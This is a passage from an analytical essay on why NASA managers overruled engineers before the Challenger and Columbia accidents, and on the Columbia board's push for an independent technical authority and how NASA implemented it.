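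All this explains Columbia better than Challenger, where Boisjoly and Thompson did speak up and their managers overruled them. Silence only partly explains Columbia, too. Engineers made three requests for pictures in the first five days, so some of them did speak up in time. On The CyberWire's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* (2025), Edmondson included Columbia among disasters that were "literally avoidable had people spoken up in a timely way". But managers would also have had to act on what they heard, and a rescue might still have failed.

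### What happened to the engineers

The known damage to Thiokol engineers' careers came after the accident, when they spoke to investigators. After McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the teleconference and Boisjoly read it his memo, Thiokol reorganised its staff and moved both men into jobs with less contact with NASA. Charles Locke, the company's chairman, told a House committee in June 1986 that McDonald had been harsh about NASA during the investigation, and that Thiokol had to avoid friction with the agency while it was redesigning the joint. He denied that the moves were meant to punish anyone but admitted that the company should have thought about how they would look.

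Members of Congress had treated the moves as punishment, and Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts because of them. By the time Locke testified, McDonald was in charge of the task force that would redesign the joint. Congress's threat to Thiokol's business gave the company a strong reason to reinstate him, and he probably would not have got the job so soon without it. Other engineers could hardly count on the same protection, since few disputes within a company attract the attention of a presidential commission and Congress.

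Letters of Note's *the result would be a catastrophe* (2009) recounts that colleagues shunned Boisjoly and that he was forced out of the company. In the curriculum vitae published by the Online Ethics Center, he described a "destroyed career" and an industry that had blackballed him after 27 years in aerospace. He built a new career as a forensic engineer, investigating failures such as collapsed ladders, and gave more than 550 lectures on ethics and organisations. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988, and Utah's engineering societies named him engineer of the year in 1994.

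Ebeling called the engineers together on the afternoon before the Challenger launch, but ten years later he told *60 Minutes* that he should have done more. Rocha told ABC after the Columbia accident that he regretted not speaking up at the meeting Ham chaired.

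## Did pressure, culture or honest disagreement lead managers to overrule the engineers?

In both cases the managers said they had relied on the best engineering judgement available. Some investigators and scholars instead think that the launch schedule and a customer's wishes pushed managers towards their decisions, while others think that after years of routine, managers no longer saw the danger. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

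### The schedule and the customer

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach space, which meant flying often. One early plan called for a mission a week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the programme, and that NASA would probably not have completed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

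When one customer asked to move a satellite to a later flight, NASA had to rearrange the payloads of four missions. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield called the simulator hours needed to train two upcoming crews "ridiculous" and said somebody would have had to ask for a delay. At Kennedy, many contract employees worked at least 72 hours a week. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident on 6 January 1986, three weeks before Challenger's launch, when mission 61-C lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its scheduled lift-off.

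This evidence shows a programme under strain, but does not link that strain to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Its chapter on safety added that NASA might have coped with the pressure if it had kept to its old, thorough procedures. NASA was also still able to delay or cancel launches. It called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, and in 1985 it cancelled mission 51-E days before launch because of a faulty satellite. But the crosswinds exceeded a written limit. The O-rings had no temperature limit, and pressure may have the most influence when no rule requires a delay.

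The Rogers Commission was blunter about Thiokol, which it said had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. The best evidence for this is the order of events. Marshall's managers criticised Thiokol's recommendation against launching, and Thiokol's managers talked in private and then recommended launching, with no new test results. Thiokol's Robert Lund told the commission that he had "never had those kinds of things come from the people at Marshall". NASA's contracts probably added to the pressure. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) criticised them for emphasising mainly cost and schedule.

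Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager that night, denied that Marshall's remarks had swayed him. He thought they had probably bothered the engineers more than the managers, who dealt with such people all the time. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But Thiokol had commercial reasons for caution as well as for launching. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that the company might lose the contract if it failed to fix the joint, and a destroyed shuttle would hurt Thiokol more than a two-day delay. A wish to please Marshall could have led Thiokol's managers to approve the launch only if they already thought disaster unlikely.

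### The Node 2 deadline

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was under pressure to launch Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a schedule. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet that date.

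Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 launch. By December 2002 the programme managers were telling Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, that Node 2 would probably fly a month or two late, but they kept the target. They had already planned to work through holidays and add a third shift. Columbia's last flight, in early 2003, was not going to the station, but NASA intended to modify the shuttle straight after landing so that it could fly there later that year.

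Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure. Workers disagreed, and one said of the schedule, "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". The board believed the workers, but concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam.

A more direct link is that Linda Ham was also responsible for preparing the next mission, STS-114, and most of her questions about the foam strike concerned that flight. While Columbia was still in orbit, managers assumed it would return safely and arranged to have photographs of its left wing taken after landing and rushed to Johnson, to help make the case for launching STS-114.

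The main difficulty with blaming schedule pressure is that NASA had grounded the entire fleet in the summer of 2002, under the same deadline, because of technical problems found on the orbiter Discovery. The grounding used up much of the spare time in the schedule, but managers accepted the delay because they thought those problems could destroy a shuttle. The schedule explains why nobody wanted another serious problem, but not why NASA had never treated foam as one.

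### Vaughan's case against misconduct

Some accounts of Challenger treated the launch as close to a crime. Feynman compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia board rejected the comparison in the chapter that Vaughan largely wrote. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas a series of reviews had led NASA's managers to believe that each flight was safe.

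Vaughan sets out her alternative in *NASA Cultures*, a section of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. She argues that by the 1980s NASA had a *culture of production*, in which efficiency, punctuality, and respect for hierarchy and procedure were part of doing the job well. In her account, a manager who kept to the schedule did not feel that he was giving in to pressure, and he took following the rules as proof that he had done everything possible for safety. The House Committee on Science and Technology judged the managers much more harshly, but it agreed that the Flight Readiness Review for Challenger had followed established procedure.

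Her second idea is *structural secrecy*, the way an organisation's layers and divisions can hide how serious a problem is even if nobody is trying to hide it. For example, Arnold Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that in the summer of 1985 Marshall and headquarters reviewed the O-ring problem without involving him, although his office sat between them. Marshall also ordered new motor casings to test changes to the joint, but the money went directly between Marshall and headquarters. If the budget had passed through his office, Aldrich said, he would have known that "something was going on here that I ought to know about".

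A serious objection to the cultural explanation is that Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald worked in the same culture, with the same schedule and reviews, and reached the opposite conclusion from the managers. Culture may explain why NASA's managers found McDonald unconvincing, but he had still warned them.

The other objection is that managers followed the rules selectively. The House committee found that Stanley Reinartz may have violated NASA's policy on readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference to Jesse Moore. It also found that NASA waived its own launch commit criteria on the day of the launch without a valid technical reason. During Columbia's flight, the Mission Management Team skipped the daily meetings its rules required, while NASA apologised to the military because engineers had not used "proper channels". Vaughan acknowledges this, saying that the rule about following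 rules did not apply to management. But if culture explains both obeying and ignoring the rules, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the explanation. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who contributed to the same section, called organisational culture a "slippery concept".

Her argument that managers did not deliberately gamble is stronger than the wider theory. Nothing in the testimony suggests that any manager expected to lose the crew. Managers could still have been negligent if they sincerely believed something they should have checked. The Columbia board said that its attention to history and organisation did not relieve individuals of responsibility.

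### Bad engineering, sincerely believed

The House Committee on Science and Technology thought the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication, as the Rogers Commission had concluded. The committee said that every level of shuttle management had received information about the joint and that NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs. It also complained that NASA's internal system sent out too much information, with little indication of what was important.

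*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, also argues that the Rogers Commission interpreted earlier events in light of the accident, and it presents the managers' side more sympathetically. The O-rings leaked in the 1977 pressure tests that revealed joint rotation, yet Thiokol's report called the burst test "a complete success". The company's reason was that it had loaded and unloaded the same rings twenty times, and they leaked only in the last few cycles. Thiokol thought each cycle had pushed the rubber a little further into the gap, which would not happen in a motor that fires once. Six more full motor firings followed, and none leaked.

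Leon Ray and others at Marshall looked at the same tests and saw a bad design. Ray later told investigators that he had felt free to telephone anybody at Marshall about his concerns, which suggests that the hierarchy had not silenced him. His managers heard him but preferred the evidence from the test firings. George Hardy later thought that those tests had been too few and too mild, because Marshall had saved money by testing whole motors and doing less work on the parts. Some of this comes from interviews with people who had reputations to protect, but the test reports, written before any shuttle had flown, show the same confidence in the design.

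Still, "poor technical decisions" describes what happened more than it explains why competent people kept making such decisions. The committee partly blamed the schedule. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure. But it was too quick to dismiss poor communication as a cause. It said that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, but Robert Ebeling's view that Thiokol should stop shipping motors had never reached anyone who could act on it.

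The managers examined warnings harder than reassurance, which one would not expect if they were simply weighing evidence. Mulloy criticized the engineers' argument about temperature in detail, then accepted a fax that rested on the data being inconclusive. Ham's team took Calvin Schomburg's word about the wing but asked other engineers to prove a "mandatory need" for pictures. The managers may have acted in good faith, since confident people naturally want more evidence before changing their minds, but their approach conflicted with NASA's rule that the burden of proof was on those arguing for flight.

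These explanations are more compatible than their advocates sometimes allow. Years of technical decisions had convinced managers that O-ring damage and foam strikes were minor. Given that belief, they would see almost no benefit in a delay, and the schedule made its drawbacks feel serious. I expect nobody in this position felt they were choosing between punctuality and lives. The mistaken belief probably mattered most, because NASA did stop for dangers it thought were real.

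### What each explanation would change

NASA tried some version of every obvious remedy after Challenger, so the years up to 2003 offer a rough test.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | What happened after 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Different people | NASA appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy, but old practices returned |
| Schedule and customer pressure | Different incentives, such as a realistic flight rate | NASA stopped calling the shuttle "operational", then committed itself to the Node 2 date |
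| Poor technical judgement | Different rules for testing and tracking problems | NASA introduced the "in-family" label to focus attention on new problems, and foam got less attention as a result |
| Culture and structural secrecy | A different structure, with people able to challenge the programme | NASA created a headquarters safety office but withheld the direct authority that the Rogers Commission wanted |

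Replacing people has the worst record of the remedies, since similar failures happened again under new managers. The other remedies were tested less. Vaughan points out that the Rogers Commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, although the White House and Congress controlled the resources. Managers therefore couldn't carry out that recommendation alone. The safety office was weak, so its failure doesn't show that a strong one would have failed.

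### Was Columbia an echo of Challenger?

Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further and claimed that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the first accident.

The most revealing similarity is that NASA caused its own lack of evidence. It had classed O-ring damage and foam strikes as tolerable, so it spent little on testing them. When engineers became worried, managers asked for numbers the engineers didn't have, because nobody had run the tests. The managers then relied on the earlier judgement that the problem was acceptable. In both cases, they ended the discussion by asking for comments and took silence as agreement.

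The two decisions differed in other ways.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch | With the crew in orbit |
| Discussion | 34 people in one evening, following a formal pattern | Many people over sixteen days, with much informal advice |
| Earlier warnings | Years of worried memos about the joint | No similar paper trail about foam |
| First acceptance of damage | After the second flight | Before the first flight, when NASA budgeted for tile repairs |
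| Dependence | Thiokol needed NASA's business | NASA needed Boeing to interpret Crater |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them to the teleconference | They attended meetings and agreed |

The Columbia board sometimes made the two accidents look more alike than they were. It said that the histories of O-rings and foam had "identical trajectories", and compared the foam's loss of anomaly status with a demotion of the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R. But the joint's official rating had moved the other way, from 1R to 1. Vaughan had also developed her theory from Challenger before she studied Columbia, so she already had a pattern to look for.

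The claim fits how managers reasoned, which stayed much the same even though the people, hardware and contractors changed. It fits less well with how the disputes unfolded, and those differences call for different remedies. Thiokol's engineers needed their objection to remain in force after their own managers had withdrawn it, while Columbia's engineers needed someone who could order an inspection before they had proved that anything was wrong.

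### What two accidents can show

Of the shuttle's first 113 flights, 111 returned safely, many of them under the same tight budgets, deadlines and hierarchy as the two that were lost. Investigators searched e-mails and notes from those two flights and questioned the people involved. Nobody searched as thoroughly for cases where managers had overruled engineers before a safe flight. Thiokol's managers had made a similar mistake when they looked for a temperature effect only among the flights with damage.

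This makes it impossible to say how dangerous it was, on average, to overrule an engineer. If managers rejected only two objections this serious in the shuttle's history, every rejection ended in disaster; if they rejected 200, one in a hundred did. Even a one-in-a-hundred risk would be far too high to take to avoid a short delay or a request for photographs. But the larger number would change how we judge the managers, because people who have heard many false alarms have some reason to doubt the next one.

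On the morning of Challenger's launch, NASA overruled Rockwell's objection to the ice, relying on a calculation that falling ice would miss the orbiter. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, later analysis showed that the ice had travelled far enough to hit the shuttle. The ice caused no identifiable harm. If the booster joint had held, the safe flight would probably have seemed to prove NASA right about the ice, and few outsiders would have heard of Rockwell's doubts.

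NASA halted shuttle launches for a cracked fuel duct, wiring faults, and cracks in the ball strut tie rod assembly. Each of these problems could clearly have led to the loss of a shuttle, whereas NASA had come to see O-ring erosion and foam strikes as a nuisance. This supports the view that how managers treated a new warning depended largely on how NASA had already classified the problem. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had recorded how hard the engineers had to argue for those halts.

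## Why did the Columbia board want an authority independent of the shuttle programme?

The managers who decided which shuttle problems counted as dangerous were also responsible for the schedule and the budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to give that job to an *independent technical authority*, a body of engineers inside NASA but outside the shuttle programme. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could approve exceptions to them. The Rogers Commission had asked for something similar 17 years earlier, but NASA had set up only part of it.

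### The silent safety staff

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and they were not represented on the Mission Management Team that cleared Challenger to launch.

Headquarters had few safety staff to invite. The Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that Bunn's staff checked.

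Bunn told the commission that his people, who were responsible for spotting trends, had the O-ring data but had never put it together. If they had, he said, it "just jumps off the page at you." Field-joint damage was known to have occurred on only one of the first nine flights. The commission said it occurred on more than half of the next sixteen, though its own damage table lists seven, counting Challenger. On either count, the rate had risen sharply.

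Johnson's safety department offered little protection when its own director thought that flights had become routine. In March 1983 Martin Raines, who ran safety, reliability and quality assurance there, proposed that the projects report fewer problems to the programme manager at Level II. The programme manager's office approved the change, which ended the requirement to report flight-safety problems and trends. Raines later explained that the old reports were not productive once the shuttle was operational. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of open problems to Johnson, and it went to an engineer in flight control.

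The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report to the NASA Administrator and have "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency. It also wanted the programme manager to control all shuttle funding and work at the field centres, because Marshall had kept too much to itself. Both ideas made sense, but they worked against each other. By 2003 the programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical specifications, the waivers and safety. Harold Gehman, the Columbia board's chairman, objected to this at a hearing that September, recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). He said that if the schedule came first, the programme could trade away safety upgrades to meet it.

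### An office without authority

NASA created the new safety office in July 1986 and chose George Rodney to run it. He came from Martin Marietta, which built the external tank. According to NASA's account, the agency also moved the quality staff at Marshall and Kennedy out of the engineering departments. It planned to increase its safety workforce by about 24 percent in 1987 and 35 percent in 1988, and was setting up a channel outside the normal chain of command for reporting hazards.

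These were improvements, but Rodney's office mainly wrote policies, ran audits and reported on the programmes. Each centre's safety director reported to the head of that centre. The Columbia board found that Rodney never had the direct authority the Rogers Commission had wanted, and that safety work still depended on the programmes and centres for money.

Outside reviewers repeatedly noticed that NASA's safety offices lacked independence. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". The safety offices at the field centres got most of their money from the activities they were checking. The auditors wanted headquarters to fund these offices instead, but NASA never made the change.

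In 1999, after several close calls, NASA appointed a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Harry McDonald. It found that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, and that safety staff were still not independent enough. In 2002, a task force on contracting out shuttle work similarly concluded that NASA had no truly independent safety organisation with the power to halt a critical part of a mission.

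However, some independent reviewers had missed the danger. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the design of the booster joint. In November 1996 the panel reported that handing the shuttle to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. No outside group had warned about foam either. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that this had struck his board "right in the forehead like a two-by-four".

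The Columbia board wanted engineers who were independent but also worked on the shuttle's problems every day, because a visiting panel can investigate only what it thinks to ask about. Sheila Widnall, an aerospace engineer on the board, added that standing outside committees tend to lose their urgency.

### What the safety staff lacked in 2003

The Columbia board found that shuttle managers bought safety services from the field centres, so a programme's budget determined how much checking it got, and managers could reduce scrutiny by paying for less. The safety engineers also depended on the programme for their jobs. NASA had given the board a quite different account in its first briefings, saying that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble.

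One official at Johnson held four safety roles. He headed the centre's shuttle safety division, which supplied safety staff to the programme, and was also the programme's safety manager. He represented the headquarters safety office at critical points, and before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered his own work. NASA's Inspector General had criticised the overlap between these jobs in March 2001.

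The safety staff also could not do detailed analysis of their own, so they had to either accept the programme's engineering or argue against it in meetings with people who almost always knew more. During Columbia's flight, they sat with the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team but hardly spoke.

The board blamed this silence on the lack of independent resources. That is plausible, but nobody can tell how much of the silence was due to money. Independent safety staff might still have believed the Crater analysis, as most managers did. Their lack of means to test it seems the stronger explanation. After the accident, the board showed that foam could do considerable damage by firing it at carbon panels. The board thought that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests.

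### The eight duties

The board responded mainly with recommendation R7.5-1, which called for a "Technical Engineering Authority" with at least eight duties. Most of these duties relate to a particular step in the history of the O-ring or foam problem.

The authority would write and maintain the shuttle's technical standards. The booster joints had no temperature limit when Challenger flew, and anyone responsible for their standards would have had good reason to set one after the cold flight of January 1985. The foam needed no new standard because NASA already had a strict one.

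Nobody outside the programme could enforce the foam rule. Under R7.5-1, only the authority could have granted a waiver for a tank that shed foam, and Mulloy could not have kept lifting his own launch constraint. But the authority would have inherited a large backlog. In 2003 NASA listed 4,222 items as Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. With so many to consider, the authority might have approved most of them routinely.

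The authority would analyse trends and risk, which Bunn's staff had not done for the O-rings. NASA's problem database held only the foam strikes declared In-Flight Anomalies, so a search of it would have undercounted the strikes. An authority with its own analysts could have counted them in the launch films. It might then have caught the errors in the estimate that the next tank had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam.

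The board wanted the authority to keep the hazard reports and the analyses of how each part could fail. The Rogers Commission found that on 7 March 1986, five weeks after Challenger's loss, the tracking system at Marshall still rated the field joint 1R, meaning that it had a backup, although the official rating had changed more than three years earlier. A single owner might have corrected the records, and managers would then have had less excuse for relying on the second ring.

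*Integrated hazard analysis* is the study of how a fault in one part of the vehicle could harm another. The Marshall and Johnson space centres closed the foam loss on STS-50 with two contradictory explanations, which could not have happened with a single analysis of the tank and the orbiter. Yet by 2001 the programme had stopped requiring Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle. The office responsible for integration did not cover the orbiter, and the Columbia board asked NASA to correct this in a separate recommendation, R7.5-3.

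Deciding what counts as an anomaly would probably have been the independent authority's most valuable duty in Columbia's case. The programme's control board had declined to call the foam loss on STS-112 an anomaly. An outside authority could have classified it as one, which would have put the foam before Columbia's readiness review. The same power might have helped once Columbia was in orbit. Recommendation R7.5-1 does not mention ordering photographs, but elsewhere the Columbia board wrote that an independent body should be able to intervene after launch when an anomaly occurs.

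Verifying launch readiness before STS-113 would have required the authority to check the external tank project's reasons for flying, two of which were false. Verification would have helped Challenger only if the authority had stayed involved until lift-off, because the formal review took place too early for the cold to be considered.

The board wanted NASA to recertify the shuttle before flying it beyond 2010, and the independent authority would have approved the terms. Recertification was not at issue in either accident. The nearest parallel is the set of full-scale joint tests that NASA declined to run in 1980. An authority with power over certification could have insisted on them, though the tests would have gone no colder than 40°F (4°C).

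The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or cost. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the authority's staff would be rewarded for raising problems. He also warned that the staff would cost money, because NASA would have to hire them and give them careers.

A second recommendation, R7.5-2, was to give the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety. The Rogers Commission had asked for something similar in 1986. The new proposal was R7.5-1, which would move technical decisions from the programme to engineers outside it.

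### Advice, a veto and ownership

The 2002 task force had proposed a simpler remedy, in which NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety organisation would each hold a "key" to launch. The third key would let the safety organisation stop any flight by refusing to certify it. The Columbia board agreed that somebody independent should have the power to halt a launch, but called the third key less than "a perfect solution".

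The headquarters safety office already signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but shuttles still flew with the foam problem. A veto would have given the office more power, but anyone with a veto still comes in at the end, when everyone else wants to launch, and may have only the programme's charts to go on. Thiokol's managers, for example, had such a veto over Challenger's launch and gave it up.

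If an independent authority owns the technical requirements, the programme has to ask it for an exception. This matters most when nobody can prove that a flight is safe or that it is dangerous.

| Power | What the holder can do | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Object, and hope that managers listen | The flight goes ahead unless managers choose to stop it |
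| Final veto | Refuse to certify the flight | The flight goes ahead unless the holder is willing to stop it on a doubt |
| Ownership of the requirement | Grant or refuse an exception | The requirement stands, and the flight waits |

When an independent authority owns the technical requirements, those who want to fly must again prove that it is safe to do so. This applies only where a requirement exists, so the authority's duty to write standards matters as much as its power to waive them.

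An independent authority can also be too strict. Its engineers have no responsibility for the schedule, so they lose little by refusing an exception and might ground the shuttle over harmless defects. The board wanted them to have a voice "equal to" the programme manager's, but sole power over waivers would give them more power than the manager whenever a requirement was at stake. Gehman said that the board had specified what the authority should do and left the organisation chart to NASA. NASA therefore also had to work out how to settle a deadlock between the two.

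### The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation

The board modelled its proposal on three organisations it thought handled dangerous technology well. One was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear power plants in American warships, from design to disposal. It had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement.

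Naval Reactors also encourages dissent. Its leaders teach that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management has to do the critical examination itself. Reinartz and Ham instead took silence as agreement. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident in a seminar, and senior NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session. The board found that NASA did not use its own accidents in this way to train new engineers or future managers.

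The second model was SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding in submarines that the Navy set up in 1963, two months after losing the Thresher. A manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from two groups, one that has final authority over the requirements and another that verifies compliance. The board's recommendations R7.5-1 and R7.5-2 divide these roles in much the same way.

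The board's figures for the Navy are hard to compare with the shuttle's. Shuttles had travelled some 420 million miles, against 127 million for nuclear warships, but in only about three years in orbit, less time than the warships had operated. Neither distance nor time measures the danger well, because Challenger and Columbia were both lost to damage done during launch, which takes minutes. The Navy could also learn from many similar reactors running for decades, whereas NASA had flown 113 missions.

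The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre with about 3,200 employees that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers follow a launch from the first design requirements to the analysis after the flight, using their own laboratories and tests. Before lift-off, the corporation sends the Air Force a formal letter verifying that the rocket is ready. The board reported that this process had cut engineering errors and produced a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

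These percentages are weak evidence that independent checking reduces failures. They come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing in September 2002, so the organisation was reporting on its own success. The board gave no launch counts, dates or types of rocket. New rockets fail more often than established ones, so if commercial companies were flying more new designs, they would have had more failures regardless of who did the checking.

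The percentages may also come from few launches. The smallest counts that round to them are one failure in 34 launches and six in 41. With counts that small, a gap at least this wide in Aerospace's favour would appear by chance about one time in eleven, even if the checking made no difference. Larger counts would make chance a poor explanation, but differences between the rockets could still account for the gap. The shuttle had failed on 2 flights in 113, or 1.8 percent, which is better than the rate the board held up as a model. That comparison is also unfair, because the Air Force's rockets carried no crew, but it shows that a failure rate alone is weak evidence about an organisation.

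Aerospace also has a different role from Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. They own requirements, while Aerospace, as the board describes it, mainly verifies that a rocket is ready. Its letter is closer to an additional launch approval, though one backed by years of independent analysis. If Aerospace's record is as good as the board believed, a final check may work well when the people making it have their own evidence.

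The board also chose only successful organisations as its models. It did not look for organisations that had an independent authority and failed anyway, or for safe ones that had none. All three had other strengths, such as long experience, heavy training or freedom from budget pressure. The comparison is good evidence that a dangerous programme can work when an outside body owns its requirements, but weaker evidence that this arrangement kept the three organisations safe.

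### Two theories of accidents

The board also drew on two theories of accidents. *High reliability theory* holds that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can make up for human error and avoid catastrophe even with dangerous technology. *Normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that complex systems will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways, however hard people try to prevent it.

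The board thought neither theory fully explained Columbia, and it took something different from each. High reliability theory described the culture the board thought NASA needed, in which people learn from small mistakes, know when to let local experts decide and believe they can prevent accidents. The board did not want NASA's managers to think of accidents as inevitable, because they might then accept risks they could remove.

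The board took a warning from normal accident theory that every extra safeguard adds people, paperwork and connections, which can fail in new ways. For example, NASA had nominally separate safety reviews at the centre, in the programme and at headquarters, but the official with four roles had a part in all of them.

That warning also applies to the board's own remedy. An independent authority would need new staff and new procedures for dealing with the programme, and managers might become less careful because somebody else was responsible for the requirements. The board reduced this risk by transferring existing powers from the programme to the authority instead of adding another review at the end.

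The board chose a change of structure because it seemed to have the best chance of working. The board had also considered changes to NASA's policies and procedures, which it thought useful but too limited, and grounding the shuttle, which it did not think necessary. Even so, Kenneth Hess, an Air Force general on the board, told the House Committee on Science that "organization alone is not going to fix the problem". He said managers at every level would have to accept the change until it became the way NASA responded in a crisis.

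## What happened when NASA set up an independent technical authority?

NASA's first reform after Columbia was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it began setting up before the accident board had published its report. NASA (2004) described the centre as a source of independent testing, analysis and review for the whole agency. The centre could check a programme's engineering, which the safety staff had been unable to do during Columbia's flight, but it controlled no requirements and was not the authority the board wanted. At the House Committee on Science hearing in September 2003, chairman Sherwood Boehlert complained that NASA was "trumpeting" changes to its safety organisation that did not seem to address the board's findings.

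### The first authority, 2004–2005

NASA's administrator had appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check the agency's response to the board. In a 2004 interim report, the group found that the technical authority was still being planned and was far from ready to be evaluated.

The policy, issued in November 2004, made NASA's Chief Engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his powers to senior experts called *technical warrant holders*. Each was responsible for one engineering discipline or one major system. They could change the standards in their field and grant or refuse waivers, and they were paid from a budget outside the programmes. In its final account of the return to flight, NASA (2007) counted warrants in 26 critical areas, including every major shuttle system. The arrangement was close to what the board had recommended.

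Many people inside NASA resisted the independent technical authority. According to the Return to Flight Task Group, some safety staff felt demoted when they had to give up certain standards and waiver powers to the engineers, and again when NASA moved the Engineering and Safety Center from the safety office to the Chief Engineer. The field centres argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters. These disputes delayed the final structure until shortly before the shuttle flew again, and some warrant holders were not due to be in place by then.

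NASA only partly followed the board's other major recommendation, to give the headquarters safety office its own money and direct authority over shuttle safety staff. Before the accident, shuttle managers had approved about 99 percent of the money spent on shuttle safety. The new plan cut this to about 70 percent, most of which paid for the contractors' safety staff. The headquarters safety chief gained power over hiring, removing and appraising each centre's safety director. But NASA kept the centre directors in the chain of command, and the Task Group recorded that NASA had chosen not to comply fully.

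### The Task Group's verdict and the foam on STS-114

The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations the Columbia board wanted carried out before the next flight. The three unmet recommendations were all technical. The tank still shed debris that could cripple an orbiter, the orbiter was still vulnerable to it, and astronauts had no dependable way to repair the damage. NASA met the recommendation on organisational change, but the board had required only a detailed plan for it before launch. When the Task Group looked at how the plan was working in practice, it called the results "mixed".

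Seven members of the task group were harsher in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that rank and force of personality still often settled important questions that should have been decided on the evidence. "More people were talking, but not many more were listening," they wrote. NASA had never set a launch date more than a year ahead, so engineers kept choosing fixes they could finish quickly. Many said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for more than two years. The new Engineering and Safety Center also had trouble being heard. Ralph Roe, who had run the orbiter office during Columbia's flight and now worked for the centre, formally asked for a pause to evaluate the new debris models. The members say his request was ignored, although the centre later carried out a limited review.

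The members' most damaging example was how the shuttle programme avoided waivers. Critics had often told the programme that it had too many, and it had become reluctant to add more. In February 2005, the external tank project said it would list the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which would remove the need for waivers. Control over waivers gives a technical authority little power if the programme can avoid requesting them. The members also found that the programme often built or modified hardware before writing any requirements for it, so there were no requirements to waive.

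Discovery launched on STS-114, the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster, on 26 July 2005. A piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off the tank's protuberance air-load ramp, a long wedge that shielded pipes and cables from the airflow. The piece that destroyed Columbia had weighed 1.67 pounds. Discovery's foam came off at a point in the climb when it posed little danger to the orbiter.

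Other reforms worked better on the same flight. New cameras and a sensor on a boom gave managers a detailed view of the heat protection, and an astronaut removed two strips of filler sticking out between the tiles. Engineers later blamed the foam loss on changes in temperature and pressure while workers filled the tank, which could crack the foam. They had not recognised this mechanism before, so the warrant holders could have enforced a rule against shedding foam but couldn't have told anyone how to meet it.

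### Two no-go votes on STS-121

For the next flight, STS-121, NASA removed the air-load ramps. That left the *ice-frost ramps*, smaller pieces over 37 metal fittings that held the same pipes and cables, as the most worrying foam on the tank. Engineers tried a new shape, but it did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel. Managers decided to fly the old design a few more times while the engineers kept working.

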